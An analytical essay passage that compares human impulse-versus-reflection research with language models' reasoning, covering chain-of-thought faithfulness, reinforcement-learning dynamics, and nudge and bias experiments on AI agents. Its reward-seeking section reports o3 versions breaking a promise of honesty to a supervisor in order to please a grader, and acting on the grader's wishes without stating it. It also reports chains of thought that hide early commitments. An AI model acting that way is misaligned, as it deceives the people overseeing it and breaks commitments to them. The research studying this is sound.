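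A more serious gap is that the planted-error experiment did not test questions on which a model leans strongly towards the wrong answer. It kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. On the easy ones, the quick answer and the reasoned answer therefore agreed until an experimenter planted an error, so there was no wrong impulse for the reasoning to override. In the car-wash question, the quick answer is wrong and correcting it takes one step of reasoning, yet Qwen3-8B kept recommending walking even with plenty of room to reason. Judged by the model's accuracy, this is a very hard question, so on the view that task demands decide, the written reasoning should govern the answer. It may have done so, if the reasoning itself argued for walking. An experimenter could test this by planting the sentence "the car has to be at the car wash" and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

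### What training rewards in a chain of thought

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a grader (usually automatic) scores each one, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. When the grader checks only the final answer, training also makes whatever reasoning came before a correct answer more likely.

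Boppana and colleagues explain their results with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers keep to the point, have evidence for what they say, say neither too much nor too little, and are clear. Rewarding correct answers encourages relevant and well-supported reasoning, because such reasoning helps a model reach them. The reward does little to encourage brevity or disclosure that the model settled on an answer much earlier. This would explain chains of thought that are sensible and on topic but conceal an early commitment. Boppana and colleagues admit that it explains less well why models produce made-up justifications for biased answers.

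They also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning at first made stated reasoning more faithful, but the improvement stopped before the reasoning became fully faithful. That fits training that rewards faithfulness only indirectly. If a model needs its reasoning to get answers right, training will strengthen the link between the reasoning and the answers, but it won't push the model to disclose influences that don't affect the reward.

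Rewarding a model for results can also change the language of its reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies why some models' chains of thought fill up with odd and apparently nonsensical wording. He proves that reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the result allows unlimited drift of this kind, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, does not. Fine-tuning penalises any departure from the examples, but the automatic check gives the same score to any two chains that reach the same answer. In his experiments, drift arose on tasks that the original model could not have done. He also proves that any restriction on the drift restricts the reward the model can expect to receive.

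Koller found drift on the tasks where a model should depend most on its written steps. The text may therefore govern the answer even when a human reader can't tell from it what produced that answer. On easy questions, the text is readable but has little to do with the answer.

Developers can reward explanation directly. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a training set meant to encourage traits such as honesty and "metacognitive transparency", the ability to explain one's own thinking. However, a grader that reads only the conversation can judge whether an explanation is clear and plausible but can't check it against what happened in the network. Such a grader would have given high scores to Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who wrongly attributed their choices to the quality of the stockings.

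### How traits spread when nobody rewards them

A habit can become more common in training even if the grader never looks at it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes under selection. In its simplest form:

change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

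Suppose a prompt contains a leaked answer, and a model writes 100 responses, half of which never mention the leak. The grader checks only the result, and it passes 60% of the responses that omit the leak and 40% of those that mention it. If training weights responses in proportion to reward, the share that omit the leak rises from 50% to 60%. This increase of 0.1 equals the covariance between omission and reward (0.05) divided by the average reward (0.5). Omission becomes more common because it occurs more often in responses that pass, even if it didn't cause any of them to pass.

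These numbers are invented, and if the pass rates were swapped, training would make disclosure more common. The equation therefore implies that reinforcement learning can make reasoning more or less faithful, depending on which habits accompany success in a particular training set. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training.

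Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has the same aim. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They test it on different training pipelines.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes this trait more likely to emerge. For example, a habit of writing tidy code earns reward only on programming tasks, whereas thinking about the grader can earn reward on any task. In the model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is diverse enough. This result depends on the model's assumptions and does not show that the same thing happens in commercial training.

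Neither framework measures whether stated reasoning governs answers, but researchers could apply them to this by treating "mentions the cue" or "follows its own conclusion" as a trait and tracking it through training.

### Reward-seeking and the reasons a model states

A model that acts on what it thinks its grader wants is a reward-seeker. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. If a model considers cheating on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves the same as a model that never thought of cheating, so we can't tell from the output alone why it didn't cheat.

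Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure how strongly a model follows its grader by changing what the model believes. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader wants one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences reversed, then measure the difference in the two copies' behaviour. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so neither copy has an example to imitate.

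They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time when the documents presented the grader as rewarding completed tasks, and 24% when they presented it as rewarding honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference had grown from 16 points to 78. The later versions also leaned more towards the grader's preference on purely stylistic choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code.

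The training thus changed what drove the model's output, but its effect on the link between output and stated reasoning is less clear. Højmark and colleagues chose not to rely on that link. They point out that a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and that its written reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to its action. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of responses but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of responses, then, the model acted on the grader's presumed wishes without mentioning them in its text.

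Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that reasoning about graders that appeared only in the network's activations became more common during Claude Fable 5's training. This is closer to direct evidence that reinforcement learning can increase an influence that the stated reasoning omits. But the stated reasoning may not have become less informative overall, since written reasoning about graders might have increased too.

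The results may not generalise to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. This was one person's project on a model with a different training history, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

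Højmark and colleagues report that when the model broke its promise, its chain of thought often made the choice explicit, and that the model sometimes acknowledged the conflict before siding with the grader. It acted against an earlier commitment, as in akrasia, but it resembled a dieter who reconsiders, concludes that pleasure matters more today and eats the dessert on purpose. Strack and Deutsch would call that a new decision by the reflective system. If the written reasons are accurate, the late version of o3 broke its promise because training had changed what it decided to do, and no impulse had to overpower its reasoning.

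## How firm the human evidence is on when impulse wins

For a long time, psychologists mostly studied when impulses win without measuring the impulses. They gave people alcohol or a distracting task, found that these people ate more or behaved more aggressively than a comparison group, and concluded that impulses had taken over. Hofmann and colleagues point out that this evidence is indirect, because alcohol could also change what people decide to do without impairing their ability to do it.

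### Predicting behaviour from two measures

Hofmann and colleagues propose measuring each person's impulse towards a particular temptation and their deliberate standard or evaluation. Researchers then vary a boundary condition, such as mental load, and see which measurement predicts what people do. The deliberate measure should predict behaviour when people have capacity to spare, and the impulse measure should predict it when capacity is short.

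This predicted swap is more informative than a change in average behaviour. If distraction only made people careless, their choices would become more random and both measurements would predict them less well, so carelessness can't explain why one measurement starts to predict better. The method can also detect a change that the average hides. If distraction leads some people to eat more chocolate and others, with a weak impulse, to eat less, the average may stay the same even though the causes of their choices have changed.

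Some studies measure the deliberate side by asking how much people like a food. Others ask about restraint standards, the rules people follow to eat less. A person can love ice cream and still have a rule against it, so the two answers may conflict. The rule is closer than the liking to what the dieter has decided.

Hofmann and colleagues want impulse measured with an indirect test that concerns the specific temptation, leaves little room for conscious control, and gives scores that change with bodily needs such as hunger. They recommend several tests, and most of the experiments used a version of the Implicit Association Test.

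### The Implicit Association Test

The test measures how easily a person groups one kind of thing with pleasant or unpleasant things. Friese, Hofmann and Wänke (2008), in *When impulses take over*, used it to compare chocolate with fruit. Participants used two keys to sort pictures of chocolate bars, apples and tangerines, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures. In one block of 80 trials, one key was for chocolate and pleasant things, and the other was for fruit and unpleasant things. In a later block, chocolate and fruit switched keys. Someone who strongly associates chocolate with pleasant things should find the earlier block easier and respond faster in it.

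The score, usually called D, is the difference between the average response times in the two blocks, divided by the standard deviation of the response times:

D = (M<sub>fruit with pleasant</sub> − M<sub>chocolate with pleasant</sub>) / SD

If a participant averages 820 milliseconds when fruit shares the pleasant key and 700 when chocolate does, and the standard deviation is 240, the score is 120 / 240 = 0.5. A positive score means a lean towards chocolate. Everyone did the blocks in the same order, so practice could have shifted all the scores up or down. The scores can therefore be used to rank people by how much they lean towards chocolate, but not to show whether the average person leans that way. For temptations with no natural opposite, such as crisps, the researchers used a single-category version.

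Calling this score a measure of impulse assumes part of the theory, since people taking the test aren't actually reaching for food. Hofmann and colleagues defend the interpretation by arguing that people find their responses hard to control and that scores on such tests change with hunger, as an impulse should. They acknowledge that other influences also affect the scores.

### One digit or eight

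In the experiment that best fits the theory's claim about capacity, people chose between chocolate and fruit. Friese and colleagues analysed data from 85 women studying psychology in Basel. Between 2 and 18 days beforehand, the women had rated how positively they felt about chocolate and fruit. On the day, they took the Implicit Association Test. An experimenter then showed them a box that hid ten chocolate bars and ten pieces of fruit, and told them to lift it and take any five. While they chose, half had to remember one digit and half eight digits.

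The load made no difference to the average. The women took 2.64 chocolate bars with one digit in mind and 2.67 with eight, and they took about ten seconds to choose in both cases. What changed was which measure predicted their choices. Friese and colleagues fitted an equation with every measure expressed in standard deviations from the average. Without the constant and two terms that were not statistically significant, it is:

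chocolate taken = (0.44 − 0.48C) × impulse + (0.03 + 0.50C) × stated liking

Here C is 1 for people remembering one digit and 0 for people remembering eight. With one digit, the weight on the impulse measure is −0.04 and the weight on stated liking is 0.53. With eight digits, the weights are 0.44 and 0.03.

A woman's impulse score might lean towards chocolate by one standard deviation while her stated liking leans towards fruit by the same amount. According to the equation, the heavier load should then raise the chocolate she takes by 0.98 standard deviations, or about one bar out of the five items. That is a large effect for a few extra digits, but it is extrapolated from the whole group, because the study did not single out people with such a conflict.

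A weakness of the design is that the women rated their liking days before choosing but took the Implicit Association Test just before. The delay can't easily explain why the liking ratings predicted choices so well when the women were remembering one digit, but Friese and colleagues took both measures in the same session in their later experiments.

Those experiments used *ego depletion* instead of mental load. Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that an earlier effort can use up. In the crisps experiment, participants watched a violent scene from the film *City of God*, and half of them had to hide every sign of emotion. Everyone then had six minutes to taste and rate a 90-gram serving of crisps. The beer experiment used a scene from *American History X* and gave men 15 minutes with two half-litre bottles of beer, which was non-alcoholic because of the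 university's ethics rules. To give the men a reason to hold back, the researchers had told them that a task requiring skill would follow.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Implicit Preferences on Food Consumption*, tested the same idea in China with women and chocolate. The women crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On the next page, half did the same, while the others had to skip some of the e's according to a complicated rule that conflicted with the habit they had just formed.

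The table shows how strongly each measure predicted behaviour. A value of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the measure ate, drank or took half a standard deviation more.

| Experiment | People analysed | Impulse measure, control group | Impulse measure, after load or depletion | Stated liking, control group | Stated liking, after load or depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
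| Chocolate or fruit, eight digits | 85 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Crisps, hidden emotions | 66 | −0.18 | 0.34 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Beer, hidden emotions | 45 | −0.12 | 0.62 | 0.35 | −0.32 |
| Chocolate, letter rule | 95 | 0.12 | 0.55 | Not tested | Not tested |

In the beer experiment, neither figure for stated liking was statistically significant. The results for restraint standards were clearer. In the control group, men with stricter standards drank much less (−0.59), but among men who had hidden their emotions, the standards made almost no difference (0.05).

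An earlier experiment with sweets, in 2007, found the same with dietary rules. After hiding their emotions, participants ate M&M's in line with their impulse scores, and those with stricter rules ate, if anything, slightly more than others. Hofmann and colleagues compare this to people who break a diet and then abandon it for the day. This result is awkward for a theory of competing schemas, because a weakened standard should have less effect on eating but has no obvious reason to increase it.

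### Alcohol, memory and time pressure

In the alcohol experiment, women drank orange juice with or without vodka and then tasted sweets. Dietary standards predicted how much the sober women ate, and impulse scores predicted how much those who had drunk vodka ate. In their review, Friese, Hofmann and Schmitt (2008) list it as the only alcohol study that tested the prediction this way.

People also differ in working memory capacity, so researchers can compare high and low capacity without using a distracting task. *Working memory capacity and self regulatory behavior* reports three studies that do this. In one, heterosexual men looked at erotic photographs and modern art for as long as they liked. The impulse measure predicted how long men with low capacity spent on the erotic pictures, while for men with high capacity, what they had said about such material predicted it. The other studies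 found similar patterns for eating sweets and responding to an insulting appraisal.

However, the participants were not randomly assigned to have high or low working memory capacity. People with a high capacity may also describe their own tastes more consistently, and that alone could make their questionnaires better predictors. It would not explain why the impulse measure predicts better in people with a low capacity, so the full pattern is still some evidence for the theory.

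A 2006 study of choice under time pressure comes closer to testing actual conflict. Friese and his co-authors had participants choose between brand-name and generic products at a computer, and looked separately at those who said they preferred one type but leaned towards the other on the Implicit Association Test. With ample time, 90% of this group chose the type they had said they preferred. Under time pressure, more than 60% chose the other type. This is nearly the dieter's situation, but few participants had such a conflict, and they didn't receive the products they chose.

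All these studies measure impulses that people already have, and people with different impulses may also differ in other ways. An experiment by Gibson, which Friese and colleagues include in their review, partly addresses this problem. Gibson first trained participants to associate either Coke or Pepsi with pleasant things, which shifted their scores on the Implicit Association Test. The scores then improved predictions of which drink they picked, but only when they had to remember eight digits. Because Gibson created part of the association himself, the experiment is better evidence that an association drives the choice.

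### Small samples and a direct failure

The experiments in the table are small, and the beer experiment is the clearest example. Its equation has ten predictors for 45 people. Friese and colleagues acknowledge that it had only a 47% to 67% chance of detecting each of the three effects it tested for, yet they found all three. If the tests had been independent, the chance of finding all three would have been at most 0.67<sup>3</sup>, or 30%. Even 30% may be too high, because the researchers calculated the chance of detecting each effect from the effects they had just observed. They are reassured by the similar results of the other experiments.

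The p-values make those results less reassuring. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect, and psychologists conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant. The four experiments in the table include eight tests of whether load or depletion changed how well a measure predicted behaviour. If experiments are large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, about three quarters of their significant results should have p-values below 0.01, but all eight here lie between 0.014 and 0.045. The tests are not independent, since several use the same participants, but the pattern suggests that the published effects are too large and that some may be due to chance.

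The crisps experiment also shows how much a result can depend on the analysis. Among participants who had hidden their emotions, the correlation between impulse scores and crisps eaten was 0.29, which was not statistically significant. It rose to 0.47 when Friese and colleagues adjusted for how long people had gone without food. Adjusting for hunger is sensible, but they appear to have decided to do so after seeing that it was related to how much people ate.

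Some tests have not found the predicted effect. Friese and colleagues' review includes a study by Scarabis, Florack and Gosejohann in which people chose between a piece of fruit and a chocolate bar while remembering either one digit or six. The heavier memory load did not change how well the Implicit Association Test predicted their choice. The reviewers suggest that six digits may have been too few, or that choosing on a screen may differ from reaching for food. Either could be true, but if the theory works with eight digits and fails with six, it needs an independent measure of how much load is enough.

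*Self-control, implicit alcohol associations, and the (lack of) prediction of consumption* describes a more thorough failure. The researchers gave college students who were heavy episodic drinkers either a more or a less demanding task, offered some of them an incentive to restrain their drinking, and then held a taste test. They used three implicit measures, and neither the task, the incentive nor working memory affected how well any of them predicted drinking.

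None of the measures predicted how much the students drank under any condition, which makes the result harder to interpret. The measures may have failed to capture the students' impulses in that setting, and if so, the experiment was a poor test of when impulses win. It was still a fair test of the method that Hofmann and colleagues recommend.

### What happened to ego depletion

Large replications have found little evidence of ego depletion. In 2016, a project led by Martin Hagger repeated one depletion experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. Kathleen Vohs, who had published some of the best-known evidence for depletion, led another project in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants. In 2021, it reported an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

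These projects tested whether an initial effort makes people worse at a later task that needs self-control. They did not test whether it changes which measure predicts eating, and the chocolate experiment shows that the predictor can change while the average stays the same. But if the initial effort doesn't use up any capacity, the theory gives no reason to expect the predictor to change. The results for crisps, beer and M&M's would then need another explanation. Perhaps hiding one's emotions affects motivation, or the results may be partly due to chance.

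Defenders of ego depletion can reply that the tasks in the replications were too mild. In 2008, Friese and his co-authors described the evidence for the resource model as impressive, but in 2019, writing with other colleagues, he concluded that several hundred studies had left the evidence inconclusive.

The result with eight digits does not depend on ego depletion. Remembering digits occupies working memory during the choice, and the load ends as soon as the person can forget them. Friese and colleagues distinguished load from depletion at the time, although they expected both to have the same effect. They also doubted that depletion removes control altogether, and believed their depleted participants would have managed to eat very little if told to.

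Another replication tested whether bodily movement affects judgement. In a 1988 experiment by Strack and two colleagues, people rated cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale when they held a pen between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, than when they held it between their lips. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and found an average difference of 0.03 points. Strack objected that the laboratories had filmed their participants, which could have made them self-conscious. Noah, Schul and Mayo later found the effect without a camera but not with one.

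Strack and Deutsch use the pen experiment to support their claim that movements can influence thoughts and feelings. If the experiment's result were wrong, their account of approach and avoidance would lose some support, but the claim that impulses prevail when capacity is short would not, because the two claims are largely separate.

### How well implicit measures predict behaviour

The framework also depends on the Implicit Association Test predicting behaviour at least some of the time. A 2009 meta-analysis by Anthony Greenwald, who devised the test, and his colleagues found that test scores had an average correlation of about 0.27 with judgements, choices, behaviour and physiological responses. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues found about 0.15 in studies of racial discrimination. These correlations account for roughly 7% and 2% of the differences between people.

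The theory predicts low averages, so finding them does not refute it. If the test predicts behaviour only when capacity is short, an average over many ordinary situations should be low. Friese and colleagues reviewed studies that tested such conditions, and judged the evidence strong for conditions that limit a person's opportunity for control. Their narrative review counted results in the expected direction but did not estimate the average effect size or correct for unpublished failures, although they did ask other researchers for unpublished studies.

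They found much less evidence about motivation. People who care more about controlling themselves should rely less on impulse, but some studies found no such effect and others found one in an unexpected direction. In one pair of studies, men who held negative associations with gay people and had little motivation to be egalitarian still acted friendly towards a man they believed to be gay if they were good at controlling their body language. Under most dual-process theories, control requires both motivation and opportunity, so these men's associations should have shown in their behaviour.

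The conditions under which impulse is said to win have unequal support. Mental load has the best support, from experiments on choices and on conversation, though one comparable test did not find the effect. Time pressure and working memory capacity have some support. The alcohol result is plausible because alcohol impairs working memory, but very little direct evidence supports it. Ego depletion is currently too poorly supported to rely on.

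### Whether the evidence requires two systems

Even a perfect replication of the chocolate experiment would not show that people have separate reflective and impulsive systems. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that other dual-system theories could make many of the same predictions. Some theories with only one kind of process can too. In *Impulsive versus reflective influences on health behavior*, Hofmann, Friese and Wiers discuss a model by Wolfgang Stroebe and colleagues in which dieters have two competing goals, to enjoy food and to control their weight. Both goals work through the same kind of process, and the sight of good food can make the enjoyment goal dominant.

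They object that Stroebe's model needs an extra assumption to explain why distraction weakens the goal of weight control more than the goal of enjoyment. In the reflective-impulsive model, this follows from the difference between the systems. The point is fair but only modestly favours two systems, because the extra assumption may be true. A long-term goal might simply be harder to keep in mind when dinner is in front of you.

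Two-system theories typically describe one system as fast, automatic, unconscious and emotional, and the other as slow, controlled, conscious and rational. In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that nobody had shown that these features go together or that the two systems can operate separately. In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that even the features that supposedly define an automatic process don't always occur together. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear with little effort but on purpose. If processes can vary independently in whether they are intentional, controllable, efficient and conscious, there are sixteen possible combinations, and sorting them into two types is arbitrary.

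In a 2013 reply to earlier critics, Evans and Stanovich gave up most of the list and kept only the distinction between autonomous processing and processing that requires working memory. Other features, such as speed, often accompany this distinction but don't define it. The reply deals with the objection that the features don't always occur together, but it makes the theory much less ambitious. The digit experiment tests roughly this distinction, since it interferes with working memory but not with autonomous processes.

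The evidence in the table does not support everything Strack and Deutsch propose. No experiment there examines whether participants represented chocolate through associative links or in propositions. A woman who rated fruit highly may have reached that opinion by reasoning or may have reported a pleasant feeling, and the results would look the same either way. Strack and Krishna still defend the distinction in later writing, but mostly with other evidence, such as the work on negation.

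Wim De Neys has suggested that the argument over whether thinking involves one system or two can't currently be settled and makes little difference to research. Both sides can agree that some responses need more deliberation than others, and then study when people deliberate and what it changes. He and his colleagues have found that people who solve a misleading puzzle correctly often have the right answer from the start, even under time pressure and mental load. A fast answer is therefore not always an impulse that reasoning ought to correct.

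### What can be carried to another kind of system

The method used in the human studies applies to language models better than their numerical results do. A researcher would measure how strongly a heuristic favours one answer, measure separately what the model concludes when it reasons, and vary how much room it has to reason. Following the human studies, the researcher would then test whether, as that room shrinks, the strength of the heuristic predicts the answer better and the reasoned conclusion predicts it worse. This test is more exacting than counting mistakes, since average accuracy could stay the same throughout, as the average number of chocolate bars did.

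The claim about capacity has enough support to be worth testing in this way, but only as a prediction of the effect's direction. The human data don't indicate how much reasoning a model would have to lose before the effect appeared, and the published effects are probably inflated. There is also no reason to look for ego depletion in a model that has just finished a hard task, because the effect is too doubtful in people and the task leaves the network's weights unchanged.

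Hofmann and colleagues found that participants mostly behaved in line with their own standards under ordinary conditions, and that impulses predicted behaviour only when something had reduced control. If the comparison with language models holds, impulse-like processes should rarely override a model's reasoning when it has ample room to reason.

The human experiments are weakest on the event that matters most here, a person acting against a decision, because none of them recorded a decision. Participants reported their tastes or general rules, but nobody asked them, just before they lifted the box, what they were about to take. A woman who took four chocolate bars while remembering eight digits may never have decided to take fruit. When a model's chain of thought concludes "Ankara" but its answer is "Istanbul", the decision is written down. That would be a more direct observation of a decision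 not being carried out than any in the chocolate, crisps or beer experiments, though its cause would still need a separate test.

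## Whether more reasoning weakens automatic influences on a model

If a chain of thought restrains heuristics, a model that reasons before it acts should respond less to cues that offer no argument, such as a preselected option. Several experiments from 2026 come close to testing this, mostly by switching reasoning on and off. Their results vary considerably with the cue and the model.

### Shopping with defaults and recommendations

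Halimeh and colleagues adapted their simulated grocery from an experiment on human shoppers. They ran 3,600 agents, language models that read and click through a website on a user's behalf. Each agent was shopping for a meal with friends and chose one of two products in each of six categories, including milk, bread and pasta. One version of the shop preselected one product in each pair. Another labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. A control version did neither. For either nudge, half the agents saw it on one product of each pair and half saw it on the other, so agents that ignored it would pick the nudged product about 50% of the time, whatever their preferences.

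Research on nudges treats a default as automatic, because it takes effect when the shopper does nothing, and a recommendation as reflective, because the shopper has to understand and weigh it. Halimeh and colleagues therefore predicted that reasoning would weaken the default and strengthen the recommendation. On average, it did both. Agents kept the default 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with reasoning set high, which roughly halves the odds of keeping it. They chose the recommended product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it, a rise of two of the four points left to gain.

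The averages don't show the large differences between models. The table gives the estimated share of choices that followed each nudge. The recommendation figures for the two Gemini models are calculated from Halimeh and colleagues' published coefficients.

| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Recommendation, no reasoning | Recommendation, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
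| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

In the larger model from each company, reasoning cut the odds of keeping the default by about 60%, compared with about a quarter in the smaller ones. Reasoning doubled the odds that the smaller models would follow the recommendation but made no reliable difference to the larger ones, which already followed it almost every time. Halimeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison and treat it as tentative. The table suggests that the effect also varied among the larger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for nearly two thirds of the combined fall in the default columns, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed.

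Some of the Claude results could not have shown that reasoning makes a recommendation more effective, because every agent already followed it without reasoning. Switching reasoning off may also have changed little. In the letter-counting check, both Claude models usually spelled out the word in their visible answers even with reasoning off, so Halimeh and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that deliberation doesn't matter.

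In the other models, though, the amount that reasoning improved performance doesn't explain its effect on the default. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's letter-counting accuracy by 63 points, the largest gain of any model, yet the model kept the default just as often. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained only 1.4 points but stopped following the default altogether.

The agents also may not have had anything to resist. The user gave no budget and expressed no taste, so keeping the preselected milk was a good way to choose between two cartons. A customer satisfaction rating is evidence about quality, so an agent that reasons its way to the better-rated product has arguably chosen well. In Strack and Deutsch's terms, a recommendation that someone weighs and accepts works through the reflective system. An agent would face the dieter's conflict only if it had a reason to choose otherwise, for example if the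 user asked for the cheapest milk and the shop preselected the most expensive.

### Models that choose without writing

*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of model in nearly the same shop. A decision model, which Roitman would call System 1, writes no text. It assigns a probability to each available click, and the software makes the most probable click. Over 600 runs each, three decision models kept the default in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices and took the recommended product in 75%, 82% and 96%. Without a nudge, they chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time.

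Kaltenpoth and colleagues regard the stronger response to defaults as what dual-process theory predicts for fast, automatic choice. But language models with reasoning off followed recommendations (96%) more than defaults (92%). If both kinds of model stand in for System 1, their results conflict on which nudge affects it more. Kaltenpoth and colleagues caution that the experiments used different instructions and software, which may explain the conflict.

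In this shop, an agent also keeps the preselected product if it just moves on to the next category, whereas following a recommendation takes a click. Agents may therefore have accepted nearly every default because they tended to move on, not because the product attracted them. Either way, a default can strongly affect which product a model ends up with when the model states no reasoning.

### Stereotypes and neutral words

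A test that Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted from the human Implicit Association Test comes closer to measuring learned associations. The prompt lists words such as "office" and "wedding" and asks the model to write one of two names, say Ben or Julia, after each. Suppose the model gives Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words. Its score is the sum of the two stereotyped shares minus one:

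6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57

A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Bai and colleagues, who devised the test, found strong bias in models that had passed ordinary checks. GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of ambiguous questions designed to bring out prejudice. But in one example from the word test, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

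Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the test with and without reasoning on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
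| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's large fall corresponds to a drop from about 79% stereotyped pairings to about 59%, where 50% would be neutral. The GPT result is harder to attribute to reasoning, because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models with different training. Llama had no reasoning mode, so the researchers told it to think step by step. The Claude and Gemini comparisons are the only ones in which just the reasoning setting changed, and their results conflict.

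If reasoning weakens associations in general, it should weaken harmless ones too. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words that are neutral in meaning but tend to appear near pleasant or unpleasant words. "Cause", for example, tends to appear near words like "damage", and "restore" near words like "peace". The models rated the two groups about equally pleasant when asked directly, although with four words in each group this check could have missed a moderate difference. Without reasoning, the models still tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model. In the GPT and Claude comparisons, the scores were slightly higher with reasoning, but not significantly.

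Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings out values that developers trained into the models. Training discourages racial stereotypes but has nothing to do with which words appear alongside "cause". This counts against the idea that a chain of thought automatically suppresses associations, but it is consistent with Strack and Deutsch's model, in which reflection opposes an impulse only when the person has a reason to. A dieter has a rule about dessert, but few people have a rule against pairing "cause" with "agony". Training could have supplied the rule about stereotypes, and reasoning could have given the model an opportunity to apply it.

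An experimenter could test this by giving the model an arbitrary rule about neutral words, such as dividing unpleasant words equally between "cause" and "restore". If reasoning helps a model apply whatever standard it has, the rule should lower the score more with reasoning on than off. If the effect depends on training about sensitive topics, reasoning should make little difference.

A model that reasons may also be recognising the test and balancing its answers on purpose. A list that mixes "Ben", "Julia", "office" and "wedding" looks a lot like a published bias test, and reasoning gives the model more opportunity to notice this. Among the 15 stereotypes, the link between race and guilt weakened most, while the link between skin tone and pleasantness barely changed. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people. Such words might also make the test's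 purpose less obvious.

Apsel and Jones describe two ways in which reasoning could lower the score. The model's values might shape its response from the start, or it might first produce the stereotyped pairing and then suppress it. Only suppression would resemble reflection restraining an impulse. The models' thinking text could help distinguish the two, but Apsel and Jones leave that analysis to future work.

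### Longer and shorter budgets

Switching reasoning on and off is a crude test of capacity. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tried to vary the amount by setting limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. He gave seven models 30 short management decisions, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six known human biases. All answers were points on a numbered scale. If μ<sub>T</sub> is the average answer to the biased version, μ<sub>C</sub> the average answer to the neutral one and n the number of points on the scale, the bias score is:

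s = k(μ<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>C</sub>) / (n − 1)

The value of k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the shift in any model. Anchoring was the clearest human-like bias, with an average score of 0.163, which means that an irrelevant number in the prompt moved answers by about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. Four of the other biases went in the opposite direction from the human ones in all seven models, though only the framing reversal was statistically reliable.

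Kraishan's token counts show that the limits did not work as intended. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 reasoning tokens at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the limits, and 79% of its responses went over the 1,024-token one. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within them but rarely used all the tokens allowed, averaging 437 under the smallest limit and 620 under the largest. The experiment therefore shows the effect of allowing a model to reason for longer, but it hardly tests the effect of cutting its reasoning short, which would be the equivalent of the dieter's phone call.

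Kraishan concludes that the central prediction of the dual-process analogy fails in the range he tested. This is a fair objection to the general claim that slow thinking corrects bias, but a weaker one to the reflective-impulsive model. On Mussweiler and Strack's account, an anchor works through deliberation, so deliberating for longer needn't produce a better estimate. And when a language model isn't biased in the same direction as humans, the experiment contains no human-like impulse for reasoning to restrain.

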